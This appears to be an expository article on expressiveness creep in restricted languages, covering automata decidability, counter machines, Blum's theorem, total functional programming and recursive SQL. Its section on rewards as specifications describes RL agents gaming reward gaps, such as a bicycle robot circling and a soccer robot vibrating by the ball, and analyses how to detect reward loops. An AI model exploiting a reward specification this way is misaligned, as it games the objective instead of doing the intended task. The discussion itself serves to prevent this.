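# Expressiveness creep and escape hatches in restricted specification languages

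## What restricted languages are and what can be proved about them

A restricted language is a computer language that deliberately cannot express every computation. Its designers give up power so that a tool can answer questions about code written in it without running the code. Database query languages, regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and configuration files all began this way. Many have since acquired loops, recursion, memory or calls to other programs, usually one feature at a time. This drift towards general-purpose programming is called expressiveness creep.

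The best-known case for restriction comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. In *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) arranged languages on a scale from plain data such as HTML, through regular expressions and SQL, to Java and C. The further along the scale a language lies, the less anyone can tell about a program without running it. In their example, any tool can plot a weather report published as structured data, average it or combine it with other data, but if the publisher wraps the report in a Java applet, a search engine cannot even detect that it concerns weather. They advised choosing the least powerful language that suits the purpose, but cautioned that people resort to clumsy workarounds when a language is too limited for its job.

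We need four terms to state this trade-off precisely. Expressiveness is the range of things one can write in a language, regardless of how briefly. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time. A language is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory, it can express any computation a program can perform. Analysability is how much a tool can establish about a specification without trying every input.

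### One task at four levels of power

Suppose a warehouse robot keeps a log of two events, "pick" and "drop". A log is correct if the robot never drops a crate it is not holding and ends the day holding nothing. A specification is then a rule that accepts the correct logs and rejects the rest.

The least expressive way to write the specification is a fixed table of all correct logs. For logs of up to four events, the table has four lines: the empty log, pick-drop, pick-drop-pick-drop and pick-pick-drop-drop. For logs of up to twenty events, it has 23,714 lines.

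A finite automaton replaces the list with a finite set of states, a starting state, some accepting states and rules for moving between states as events arrive. If the robot can hold at most three crates, four states, one for each number of crates held, are enough for a log of any length.

Adding a stack removes the limit of three crates. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a pushdown automaton as one in which each move may also push a symbol onto the stack, pop the top symbol or leave the stack alone. The automaton accepts if it reaches its final state with the stack empty. Here it pushes a symbol at every pick and pops one at every drop. If the crates are red and blue, it can also use the stack to check that they are dropped in the reverse of the order in which they were picked.

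If red and blue crates may come off in any order, each colour has to balance separately. One stack cannot check that, but two counters can. Each event raises or lowers the counter for its colour, and the log is correct if neither counter ever goes below zero and both end at zero.

Someone who maintains such a specification will want to know whether it accepts any log at all (emptiness), since a specification that accepts nothing contradicts itself. After rewriting it, they will want to know whether the old and new versions accept exactly the same logs (equivalence), and after tightening it, whether every log that passes the new version also passes the old (inclusion). Whether an algorithm can always answer these questions depends on the class of machine and, for automata with a stack, also on whether the automaton is deterministic, meaning that it never has a choice of moves.

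| Class of specification | Emptiness | Equivalence | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Finite automaton | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| One stack, deterministic | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| One stack, nondeterministic | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Two counters | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

A finite automaton's language is empty if no accepting state can be reached from the start state, which a graph search can check. To test whether two deterministic automata are equivalent, we can run them side by side and look for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other does not. Automata with $m$ and $n$ states have only $mn$ pairs, so the search ends. According to *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (Poças, Silva and Vasconcelos, 2024), equivalence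 is known to take polynomial time for deterministic finite automata. For nondeterministic ones it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

An automaton with a stack can be in infinitely many situations, but emptiness is still decidable. The standard method collects pairs of states $(p, q)$ such that the automaton can get from $p$ to $q$ and end with the stack unchanged. Pairs $(p, q)$ and $(q, r)$ combine into $(p, r)$, and adding a push before a pair and the matching pop after it gives another pair. There are finitely many pairs, so the method finishes, and it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Majumdar proved that on a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, no algorithm can solve the problem in substantially less time than the square of the input size.

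Equivalence of deterministic pushdown automata was much harder. The question dates from the 1960s, and Géraud Sénizergues proved it decidable only in 1997. Jančar (2010), in *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*, judged even the later, simplified proofs to be rather technical and not well understood among computer scientists. The known bound on the running time is a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, whose height can grow with the input, so a proof of decidability does not guarantee a practical algorithm. Robie (2006) made a related objection to the rule of least power, that some languages deliver little power and are still complex and unpredictable.

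No algorithm can decide inclusion for deterministic pushdown automata. The run of any program can be written as a log of memory snapshots, with every other snapshot reversed. One automaton can check the steps from odd-numbered snapshots to even-numbered ones, and another, with its own stack, can check the steps from even to odd. A log that passes both checks is a full record of a program that halts. An algorithm for inclusion could determine whether every log that passes the first check fails the second, and therefore whether the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

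### Why two counters are enough

A counter machine is a finite-state machine with counters that it can increment, decrement and test for zero. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2024) lists the three instructions of a two-counter machine: increment a counter and jump to some instruction; jump to one instruction if a counter is zero, otherwise decrement it and jump to another; and halt. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that two-counter machines are Turing-complete. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) summarises the usual construction, which has three steps.

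A Turing machine consists of a finite control and an endless tape of bits with a head over one cell. Two stacks can store the tape, split at the head, with the cell nearest the head on top of each stack. Moving the head then means popping a bit from one stack and pushing it onto the other.

Next, store each stack as a number, by reading its bits in binary with the top of the stack as the last digit. A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top is the number 5. Pushing a 0 doubles the number, to 10. Pushing a 1 doubles it and adds one, to 11. Popping halves it, and the remainder is the bit that came off. (An empty stack and a stack of zeros are both the number 0. This does no harm, because the unused part of the tape is all zeros anyway.) A counter cannot double itself in one instruction, but it can with a second counter as scratch space:

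```
1: if A = 0 go to 4; otherwise lower A and go to 2
2: raise B and go to 3
3: raise B and go to 1
4: B now holds twice what A held
```

To halve the number in A, the machine subtracts 1 from A twice for each 1 it adds to B. If A reaches 0 after the first subtraction of a pair, the number's lowest bit was 1.

Two stacks and a scratch counter make three counters, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The last step packs them into one number, $2^a 3^b 5^c$, which is 864 when $a=5$, $b=3$ and $c=0$. Raising $b$ by one means multiplying by 3, which gives 2,592, and lowering it by one means dividing by 3. To test whether $b$ is zero, the machine divides by 3, checks for a remainder, and then restores the number. These operations use the same kind of loop as before and need only one more counter as scratch space. The resulting machine is extremely slow, but its speed doesn't affect decidability.

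The bottom row of the table follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. For any program, we can write a two-counter specification that ignores the log, simulates the program, and accepts if the program halts. A tool that could decide emptiness for such specifications could therefore decide whether the program halts. A tool that could decide equivalence or inclusion could do the same by comparing the specification with one that accepts nothing. Rice's theorem extends undecidability to every non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute.

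The result has two limits. First, it applies only to counters without a maximum. Two counters that stop at 1,000 have 1,002,001 combinations of values, so a machine that uses them is still a finite automaton, though a large one. Second, undecidability means that no single algorithm handles every case, but particular cases can still be easy to decide. The two-colour crate specification is a two-counter machine, for example, and it clearly accepts some logs. But its author can no longer be sure that a tool will handle whatever the next author writes.

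A machine with one counter is a kind of pushdown automaton, because a counter is a stack with one kind of symbol above a bottom marker. Adding a second counter makes the machine Turing-complete.

### How power gets in

Restricted languages most often grow because users ask for features. The users of the crate automaton tire of drawing a state for every number of crates and ask for a counter. When blue crates arrive, the users ask for a second counter. Both requests are reasonable. While the web consortium's group was drafting its rule, Bill de hÓra remarked that deliberately weak languages with power "bolted on" were so common that the principle might not be applicable. Nicol (2005) quoted his message and replied that the principle was applicable on the web. Designers can also grow a language in named stages. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn cite the web ontology language OWL, which came in Lite,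 DL and Full versions so that a tool could detect how much power it had to handle.

A language can also become more expressive by accident, when features that are harmless separately are combined. Suppose one team adds a stack to the crate language to check the order of unloading, and another adds a single counter to check a daily quota. Emptiness is decidable with either feature alone, but with both, an author can use the stack as a second counter, which makes the language Turing-complete.

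The remaining way is an escape hatch, a place in a restricted specification where the author may call code or a model written outside the language. Suppose the crate automaton gets a new event, "fragile", and a Python function decides from a camera image whether it has occurred. The automaton still has a handful of states, and every theorem about finite automata still applies to it. But the specification as a whole now includes the Python function, and questions about such functions are undecidable in general. Unlike the other two ways, which change the language itself, an escape hatch keeps the language small but enlarges the specification.

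A tool can still do some analysis of a specification that calls an outside function by treating the function as a black box that might return anything. If no sequence of return values leads to an accepting state, the specification is empty. If some sequence does, the specification may still be empty, because the function may never return those values.

### Rewards as specifications

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, describes how a reinforcement learning agent gets better at acting in its surroundings by learning to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to the agent's behaviour. It is usually a function $R(s, a, s')$ of a state, an action and the next state, as in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). A discount factor $\gamma$ between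 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The reward function thus specifies what the agent should do, and if the specification has gaps, the agent will find ways to collect reward without doing what was intended.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts two old examples. A bicycle-riding robot that earned reward for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived. A soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. Both robots could repeat a loop of behaviour and earn reward each time. If the crate robot earned 1 for each drop, it would likewise pick up and drop a single crate all day. Discounting does not prevent this, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the endless loop is worth about 50, which is more than a bonus of 10 for finishing the job.

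The goal is therefore to prove that no loop earns unlimited reward or, where the job is repetitive, that no loop does so without a genuine delivery. For a reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that reads events and outputs rewards, one can check this by removing the transitions that represent a delivery and searching the rest for a cycle whose rewards sum to more than zero. Standard shortest-path algorithms do this in polynomial time. If no such cycle exists, the guarantee holds in every environment. Finding a cycle is only a warning, since the warehouse may not allow that sequence of events.

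A stronger property is that every loop earns exactly zero reward. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks with images, calls such a reward loop-neutral. Let $F(x, y)$ be the reward for going from progress level $x$ to level $y$, and write $h(x)$ for $F(0, x)$. The loop from 0 to 0 gives $F(0,0)=0$. The loop from 0 to $x$ and back gives $F(x, 0) = -h(x)$. The loop from 0 to $x$ to $y$ and back then gives $F(x, y) = h(y) - h(x)$. So the loop-neutral rewards are exactly the differences of some potential $h$.

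A reward that instead equals the current level of progress at every step is not loop-neutral, because the agent is rewarded for standing still. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and allows twenty steps. An agent that completes nine subgoals at once and never answers receives a total reward of 18, while one that advances steadily and finishes receives 10.5. The gap in training was smaller than one might expect from this example. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding changes in progress raised full completion by 3.2 percentage points.

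With discounting, the added term should be $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term to a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and that no other kind of added term is safe without further assumptions about the environment. A ban on every loop that earns extra reward would therefore rule out some safe terms. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot sent for coffee gets an extra 0.09 for every step it waits before fetching it. The discounted extras total 0.9 whatever the robot does, so they give it no reason to wait.

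Rewards written by language models usually come without such a proof. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim invariance for its generated rewards, and warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

Counters weaken both kinds of assurance. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the potential argument can fail if the potential is unbounded. A potential is always bounded over finitely many states, but it may be unbounded over an unlimited counter. The search for loops that earn reward has a worse problem, because it becomes undecidable in general. A reward specification with two counters can simulate an arbitrary program, giving no reward while the program runs and a reward of 1 at every step after it halts. Deciding whether an agent can earn unlimited reward then means deciding whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

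## Why restriction makes specifications longer: results since 1967

Users often request features for things they can already write, but only at great length. With a limit of 1,000 crates, for example, the crate automaton needs 1,001 states, while a program with a counter needs a few lines. Computer scientists have studied such differences since the 1960s under the name descriptional complexity, and their results help explain these requests.

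### A specification with 21 states or 1,048,576

Suppose a specification should accept a string of 0s and 1s if the 20th symbol from the end is a 1. For example, a rule might require the 20th event from the end of a robot's log to be a warning.

A nondeterministic automaton accepts if at least one of its possible sequences of moves ends in an accepting state. For this rule it needs 21 states, numbered 0 to 20. In state 0 it can read any symbol and stay there. On a 1 it may also move to state 1, and each later symbol moves it one state further. State 20 is accepting and has no outgoing moves. A run therefore ends in state 20 only if it left state 0 on a 1 that had exactly 19 symbols after it.

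A deterministic automaton has no such choice, and nothing in the string shows in advance where it will end. The automaton therefore has to keep track of the last 20 symbols, which have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, and no design can use fewer states than that. Take two strings of 20 symbols that differ in the 7th place, and add the same six symbols to both. The 7th symbol is now the 20th from the end, so the automaton must accept one of the longer strings and reject the other, which it cannot do if the two original strings led to the same state. The same argument works for any other place, so each of the 20-symbol strings needs its own state.

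Any nondeterministic automaton with $n$ states has an equivalent deterministic one with at most $2^n$ states, because each new state stands for a set of old ones. Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith (2024) recount in *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* that some specifications need exactly that many.

The shorter form is harder to analyse. To compare two versions of this rule, a tool that first makes its input deterministic has to turn a specification of 21 states into one of about a million.

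### Gaps that no computable function bounds

Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer compared deterministic finite automata with several stronger notations in *Economy of Description by Automata, Grammars, and Formal Systems* (1971). Beigel and Gasarch list the results in *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (2015). A deterministic finite automaton may need $2^n$ states to replace a nondeterministic one of size $n$, and roughly $2^{2^n}$ states to replace a deterministic pushdown automaton of size $n$. Leslie Valiant later proved a double exponential upper bound for the pushdown case. For context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules with the same power as nondeterministic pushdown automata, no computable function bounds the number of states.

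For any formula proposed as a limit on the number of states, some grammar describes a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise, but only with more states than the formula allows.

Beigel and Gasarch prove a general theorem of this kind from the halting problem, but a simpler version of the argument is enough for finite automata. As in the proof about inclusion, the record of a program's run is a sequence of snapshots with every other one reversed. The specification accepts every string except the complete record of a halting run. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can implement it, and the automaton's size depends on the program's text, not on how long the program runs. Any string that is not such a record contains an error, and the automaton needs only one sequence of moves that finds it, for example by pushing one snapshot onto the stack and comparing it with the next.

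If the program runs forever, the specification accepts everything, so a finite automaton needs only one state. If the program halts after a million steps, the specification rejects exactly one string, of more than a million symbols. A finite automaton then needs more than a million states. Otherwise two different prefixes of that string would lead to the same state, and removing the symbols that the longer prefix adds to the shorter one would give a second rejected string.

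Suppose a computable function bounded the number of states. We could calculate the bound for any program's pushdown automaton and run the program for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. That would solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

Juris Hartmanis extended the result to nondeterministic and deterministic pushdown automata. According to Salomaa and colleagues, it holds even if the nondeterministic automaton comes with a formal proof that an equivalent deterministic one exists. Someone can therefore know that the weaker notation is sufficient and still have no limit on the specification's length.

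### Blum's size theorem

Manuel Blum had already proved a similar result for programming languages in *On the Size of Machines* (1967). For any language $L$ in which every program halts, and any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, $L$ can express some function whose shortest program in $L$ is longer than $f(s)$, where $s$ is the length of the function's shortest program in a general-purpose language. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a blog post written to revive the theorem, gives $2^{2^n}$ as an example of $f$.

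The proof is short if we assume that $f$ is increasing and that one can write any finite lookup table in $L$. Write a general-purpose program that contains an interpreter for $L$, the code for $f$ and some number $m$. The program does the following:

1. Compute $f(m)$ and list every program in $L$ of at most $f(m)$ characters. There are finitely many, so number them from 1 to $k$.
2. For an input $x$ from 1 to $k$, run program number $x$ on the input $x$ and output the result plus one. For any other input, output 0.

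The second step always finishes, because every program in $L$ halts. The resulting function differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on, so no program in $L$ of $f(m)$ characters or fewer computes it. But the function is zero outside a finite list of inputs, so a longer program in $L$ can compute it from a table of $k$ values.

The general-purpose program grows only with the number of digits in $m$. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 characters, then with $m = 20{,}000$ the whole program has 10,005. If $f(m) = 2^m$, the shortest program in $L$ for the same function has more than $2^{20{,}000}$ characters, a number with 6,021 digits.

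The saving comes from the interpreter, which one cannot write in $L$. A mailing-list post, *on termination*, gives the usual argument. If $L$ had its own interpreter, one could write a program $P$ in $L$ that takes any program's number, runs that program on the number, and adds one to the result. Given its own number, $P$ would have to output one more than it outputs, which is impossible.

*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* also explains the result informally. In a language where every program halts, the code has to guarantee that it will stop, whereas in a general-purpose language the programmer can prove this separately. The post's example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. For 12 and 18 this takes two subtractions. But in Gödel's System T, a language whose only loop counts down by one, the programmer has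 to add a countdown that is certain to last long enough. The sum of the two numbers is large enough, so the loop runs 30 times, although only two of those rounds are useful. The countdown adds only a line or so of code, so the example shows an inconvenience but not the enormous gap in the theorem.

### Convenience and new computations

A designer cannot tell from length alone which requests are dangerous. Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, proposed a test that helps. General-purpose languages all compute the same functions, so Felleisen asked what happens when one removes a feature. The feature adds expressive power if removing it forces a reorganisation of the whole program, but not if a fixed template can replace each use on the spot. "Expressive" in this sense does not refer to the range of things one can write in a language.

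A loop of the form `repeat s until e` adds no power to a language that has `while`, because `s; while not e do s` does the same thing. Assignment, which changes the value of a variable, does add power. Felleisen's example is a procedure that handles transactions and counts them. With assignment, the procedure increments a private counter at each transaction. In a direct translation without assignment, it takes the current count as an extra argument and returns the new count along with its result. Every call in the program then has to pass the count in and unpack the new one, so anyone checking the count has to examine all the calls.

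Felleisen conjectured that programs in more expressive languages generally contain fewer such repeated patterns, if they use the extra features sensibly. It remained a conjecture partly because Felleisen had no good definition of a pattern or of sensible use.

The paper also proves that a feature adds power if it makes two previously interchangeable pieces of code behave differently. For example, in a language without assignment, calling a function twice and discarding the first result is the same as calling it once. If the language gains assignment, the first call can change the function so that the second never returns, and a tool that merges duplicate calls is no longer correct.

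Felleisen compared general-purpose languages, but the test is also useful for restricted ones. Suppose users of the crate language want a loop that applies the same check to red, blue and green crates. This loop is only a convenience, because a preprocessor can replace it with three copies of the check, and the analysis tool never has to handle loops. If the loop should instead cover every colour that appears in the log, with no limit on how many there are, the substitution fails because the number of copies can't be fixed in advance.

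Features added for convenience can still greatly increase a tool's work. Six nested loops over ten items each expand into a million copies of the innermost body. Every decidable question remains decidable, but the tool has to work on the expanded text.

A counter with a maximum fails Felleisen's test without adding any new computations. If the crate automaton with four states must also enforce a quota of 1,000 drops a day, the straightforward translation is still a finite automaton, but it has $4 \times 1{,}001 = 4{,}004$ states, and every original state and move has to change. If the counter has no maximum, no finite automaton can replace it, so users gain computational power. The two requests look almost the same to the person making them. A designer who implements the quota with an ordinary unlimited integer may give users this new power when they only wanted a shorter specification.

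### The case for languages in which everything halts

David Turner, the designer of the functional language Miranda, advocated giving up Turing-completeness. His *Total Functional Programming* (2004) proposed ruling out programs that never finish, so that the equations in a program obey ordinary mathematics. Seo's *Total functional programming* (2015) uses the definition `loop n = 1 + loop n` to illustrate the problem. Setting `n` to 0 and subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1.

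Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) had already set out the rules and their drawbacks. A function may call itself only on a component of its argument, such as the rest of a list or the next smaller number. Because functions can take other functions as arguments, programmers can still write every function that is provably total in first-order arithmetic, which is far more than anyone needs in practice. Even much harsher restrictions leave a useful range of programs. *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Types or, Life without CONS* describes a language whose programs can read data but not build any, and can still solve the problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

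Turner estimated, from personal impression rather than a count, that "around 80%" of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey the rules. Many others obey them after a change of method. Quicksort breaks the rules, but a version of Treesort obeys them and makes exactly the same comparisons. The fast way to compute $x^n$ halves $n$ at each step, which the rules forbid, but a program can do the same work by going through the binary digits of $n$. Turner conceded that the greatest common divisor was hard to write naturally. For programs that should run indefinitely, such as operating systems, the proposal includes streams that produce one finite piece at a time.

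As a last resort, the programmer can calculate an upper limit on the number of steps, pass it as an extra argument and count down. Turner called this a sledgehammer, but in practice it avoids the enormous increase in length that Blum proved possible. In a language with ordinary arithmetic and data structures, the halting version needs only the original steps, a countdown and a formula for the limit, so it can be enormously longer than the original only if every formula for a sufficient limit is enormously long. This is true of the function in Blum's proof, whose general-purpose program has to run every short program in $L$. But a computation that someone will actually wait for finishes within, say, $2^{100}$ steps, and that limit takes only a few characters to write.

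The theorem guarantees only that some functions need much longer programs in a restricted language, and these may not be functions people want. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* concedes this but warns against fixing the permitted termination arguments in advance. The post cites the Collatz procedure, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number $n$ with $3n+1$ until it reaches 1. As of 2014, nobody had proved that this simple loop always stops, despite decades of attempts, though the post grants that the function has no practical use. An MIT memo, *Economy of descriptions and minimal indices* (1972), makes the broader claim that restricting a language's power "very often" makes its programs less succinct.

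For automata, large gaps do occur in ordinary specifications. The rule about the 20th symbol is simple and plausible, and Turner's countdown does not help with it because a finite automaton cannot include the general-purpose steps. Beigel and Gasarch distinguish natural sets of strings, such as those consisting of a block of $n$ symbols written twice, from sets constructed only to prove a theorem. They prove double exponential gaps between kinds of pushdown automata for natural sets, but their results about gaps beyond any computable bound rely on unnatural ones.

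Few programmers have taken up Turner's proposal. A 2020 workshop abstract at the programming conference SPLASH attributes the habit of making languages Turing-complete to expediency, but also states that all widely used programming languages are Turing-complete.

Guaranteed halting also does not make emptiness decidable, meaning whether a specification accepts any input. A program in Turner's language can check whether a log is the complete record of a halting run of some other program, and this check always finishes. But it accepts some log exactly when the other program halts, so deciding emptiness would require solving the halting problem. A language that keeps emptiness decidable therefore has to exclude more than infinite loops.

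## Database queries: from relational algebra in 1970 to recursive SQL

The first relational query language had no loops. In *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970), Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed storing data in relations, which are tables whose rows have no particular order, and retrieving it with a language based on first-order logic. He wrote that the language's universality lay in its "descriptive ability (not its computing ability)". Users would describe the rows they wanted, and a general-purpose host language would do any further computing.

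### What relational algebra can express

In *Relational Completeness of Data Base Sublanguages*, Codd (1972) defined the query language in two equivalent forms, one of which, relational algebra, consists of operations that turn tables into new tables. Union, intersection and difference work as they do for sets, and the product pairs every row of one table with every row of another. Restriction keeps the rows that satisfy a comparison, projection keeps chosen columns, and a join pairs rows with matching values. Division finds, for example, the suppliers who supply every part on a list. If one table lists all suppliers and another records who supplies which part, subtracting the supplier column of the second from that of the first gives the suppliers who supply nothing.

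Relational calculus describes the same results in logic, with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all". Every variable must range over tables in the database. Otherwise, a request for everything that is not a supplier could have an infinite answer. Codd gave an algorithm for translating calculus into algebra, and called a language relationally complete if it can express everything the calculus can.

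Every query in the algebra halts, because it is a finite list of operations on finite tables. If the database has $n$ rows and the query mentions its tables $k$ times, no intermediate table has more than about $n^k$ rows. Since $k$ is fixed for a given query, the running time is polynomial in the size of the data. Intermediate tables can still be very large. For example, the product of three tables of 1,000 rows each has a billion rows.

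Analysing a query is harder without a database to run it on. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order formula is true in some finite structure. For relational algebra, it is therefore undecidable whether a query returns no rows on every database (emptiness) and whether two queries always return the same rows (equivalence). Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 that both problems are decidable for queries that use only joins, projections and equality tests, but the known algorithms for equivalence can take exponential time.

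Codd expected people to add to this core. His 1972 paper states that practical use would require counting, summing and a library of functions. His 1970 paper already allowed queries to call arithmetic functions written in the host language, so the relational model had an escape hatch from the start.

### Why no query finds all descendants

Suppose a table called `family` has four rows:

| parent | child |
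|---|---|
| Ann | Ben |
| Ben | Cal |
| Ben | Dee |
| Cal | Eve |

In a table of parents and their children, a restriction finds Ann's children. Joining the table with itself finds her grandchildren, and one more join finds her great-grandchildren. The union of these three queries lists all of Ann's descendants if they span only three generations, but each further generation needs a longer query. The same problem arises with a table in Codd's 1970 paper that records which parts are components of other parts. Codd noted the table's role in "parts explosion", the task of finding everything that goes into a product.

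Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1979 that no single query in relational algebra finds all descendants in every database. *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (Gheerbrant, Libkin and colleagues, 2024) also credits Ronald Fagin, Haim Gaifman and Moshe Vardi with independent proofs. Aho and Ullman started from two principles for query languages, which *Computable Queries for Relational Data Bases* (Chandra and Harel, 1980) restates. The answer must not depend on how the database represents the data, and the query must treat values as names with no meaning of their own. A search for descendants satisfies both principles, so they give no reason to exclude it from a query language.

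The proof uses a family in which everyone has one child, so the table forms a single long chain. Going through the operations one by one shows that, on a long enough chain, every query reduces to a combination of conditions on positions, such as "$y$ is exactly 3 places after $x$" or "$x$ is second from the end". Projection is the only difficult operation, because it removes a person from the conditions. If $z$ is 3 places after $x$ and $y$ is 2 places after $z$, then removing $z$ leaves the condition that $y$ is 5 places after $x$. The numbers grow as operations combine, but for any one query they stay below some limit.

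Suppose $p$ and $q$ are two people near the middle of a very long chain, and $q$ comes after $p$ by more than that limit. Every condition has the same truth value for $(p, q)$ as for $(q, p)$, so the query returns both pairs or neither. But a correct query would return only one of them, because $q$ is a descendant of $p$ and $p$ is not a descendant of $q$.

### Two remedies: fixed points and loops

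Aho and Ullman proposed adding a least fixed point operator to relational algebra. To find every ancestor-descendant pair, a query using this operator starts with an empty table and repeatedly applies one rule, which adds every parent-child pair and adds $(x, z)$ whenever $(x, y)$ is already in the table and $z$ is a child of $y$. When the rule adds nothing new, the process stops and the table is a fixed point of the rule. It is the least fixed point because it contains only the pairs that the rule requires.

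This kind of recursion always halts, because a table with $k$ columns and $n$ possible values has at most $n^k$ rows, and every round except the last adds at least one. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi independently proved in 1982 that first-order logic with least fixed points expresses exactly the queries that a program can answer in polynomial time, provided the data come with an order. The order lets combinations of values serve as numbers, so a fixed point can build up a complete record of a polynomial-time program's run, with a row for each memory cell at each step. Without an order, the language cannot express whether a table has an even number of rows.

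Recursion makes queries harder to compare. Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that equivalence is undecidable for Datalog, a language of recursive rules without negation, although emptiness remains decidable.

Chandra and Harel added a `while` loop and variables that hold tables to relational algebra. They proved that the resulting language, QL, expresses every computable query. A query is computable in their sense if some program can answer it and if consistently renaming the values in the database changes the answer only by the same renaming. The proof uses tables as counters. The number of columns in a variable's table is the counter's value, so adding a column adds one, dropping a column subtracts one, and a test for emptiness detects zero. With two such counters QL can simulate any program, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary QL program halts.

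The loop alone would not have done this. With at most $k$ columns, $n$ values allow only $2^{n^k}$ different tables. A loop that returns to an earlier combination of tables will repeat forever, so a system could detect every infinite loop by watching for a repetition. If tables can keep gaining columns, there is no such limit, and a loop can run forever without repeating.

### WITH RECURSIVE on the family table

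The SQL standard adopted recursion in 1999, in a construct called `WITH RECURSIVE`. As Gheerbrant and colleagues explain, the standard allows only linear recursion, in which the recursive part may refer to its own result once. According to Modern SQL's *T131, “Recursive query”*, it is still an optional feature in the 2023 edition. This query finds Ann's descendants:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE descendant(name) AS (
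    SELECT child FROM family WHERE parent = 'Ann'
  UNION
    SELECT family.child
    FROM family JOIN descendant
      ON family.parent = descendant.name
)
SELECT name FROM descendant;
```

Despite its name, the construct works as a loop. Crunchy Data's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)* describes the steps. The database runs the first `SELECT` once and puts the rows in a working table. It then runs the second `SELECT` with the working table in place of `descendant`, discards any rows it has already found, and makes the remaining rows the next working table. It stops when the working table is empty.

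| Round | Working table | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Ben |
| 1 | Ben | Cal, Dee |
| 2 | Cal, Dee | Eve |
| 3 | Eve | none |

Suppose someone mistakenly enters a fifth row that makes Ann a child of Eve. Round 3 now adds Ann, and round 4 finds only Ben, who is already in the result, so the loop still stops. If the query used `UNION ALL`, which keeps duplicates, the loop would never stop.

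### Recursion that creates new values

The family query halts on every database because it only copies names that are already there. The documentation of PostgreSQL, an open-source database, has an example that doesn't. It amounts to this query:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE counter(k) AS (
    VALUES (1)
  UNION ALL
    SELECT k + 1 FROM counter
)
SELECT k FROM counter LIMIT 100;
```

Without the limit of 100 rows, the query would count forever. Replacing `UNION ALL` with `UNION` would not help, because every number is new.

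Addition and recursion together make SQL Turing-complete, if numbers can grow without limit. A two-counter machine fits in a single row, with one column for the current instruction and one for each counter, and each round of the recursion can carry out one instruction. Neither feature is enough alone. An ordinary query can add one to every number in a column and still halt, and recursion over existing values eventually runs out of new rows to add.

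The best-known proof uses a different machine. PostgreSQL wiki's *Cyclic Tag System* gives a query by Andrew Gierth that simulates a cyclic tag system, which consists of a string of bits and a repeating list of shorter strings called productions. Each step deletes the first bit of the string. If that bit was a 1, the step also appends the current production to the end. The next step uses the next production on the list. Matthew Cook had proved that such systems can simulate any program. Gierth's example has the productions 110, 01 and 0000 and starts with the string 1:

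| Step | String before the step | Production |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 110 |
| 1 | 110 | 01 |
| 2 | 1001 | 0000 |
| 3 | 0010000 | 110 |
| 4 | 010000 | 01 |
| 5 | 10000 | 0000 |
| 6 | 00000000 | 110 |

From here on every step deletes a 0, and after eight more deletions the string is empty.

The query stores each bit in its own row, with the step number and the bit's position. In each round, it drops the bit at position 0 and lowers every other position by one. If the dropped bit was a 1, a join uses the step number modulo 3 to fetch the current production, and the query appends the production's bits to the end of the string. When no bits are left, the round returns no rows and the recursion stops.

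The query creates new values for the positions and step numbers. If it could use only numbers already in the database, they would limit the string's length. Because the query can simulate any program, no tool can decide for every recursive SQL query whether it will halt. Some databases therefore stop a recursion after a set number of rounds.

### Why users avoided recursion, and the keyed variant

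Turing-completeness did not make recursive SQL popular. Hirn and Grust (2023) say in *A Fix for the Fixation on Fixpoints* that only simple uses prevail in practice, such as transitive closure and bills of materials, which are Codd's parts explosion from 1970.

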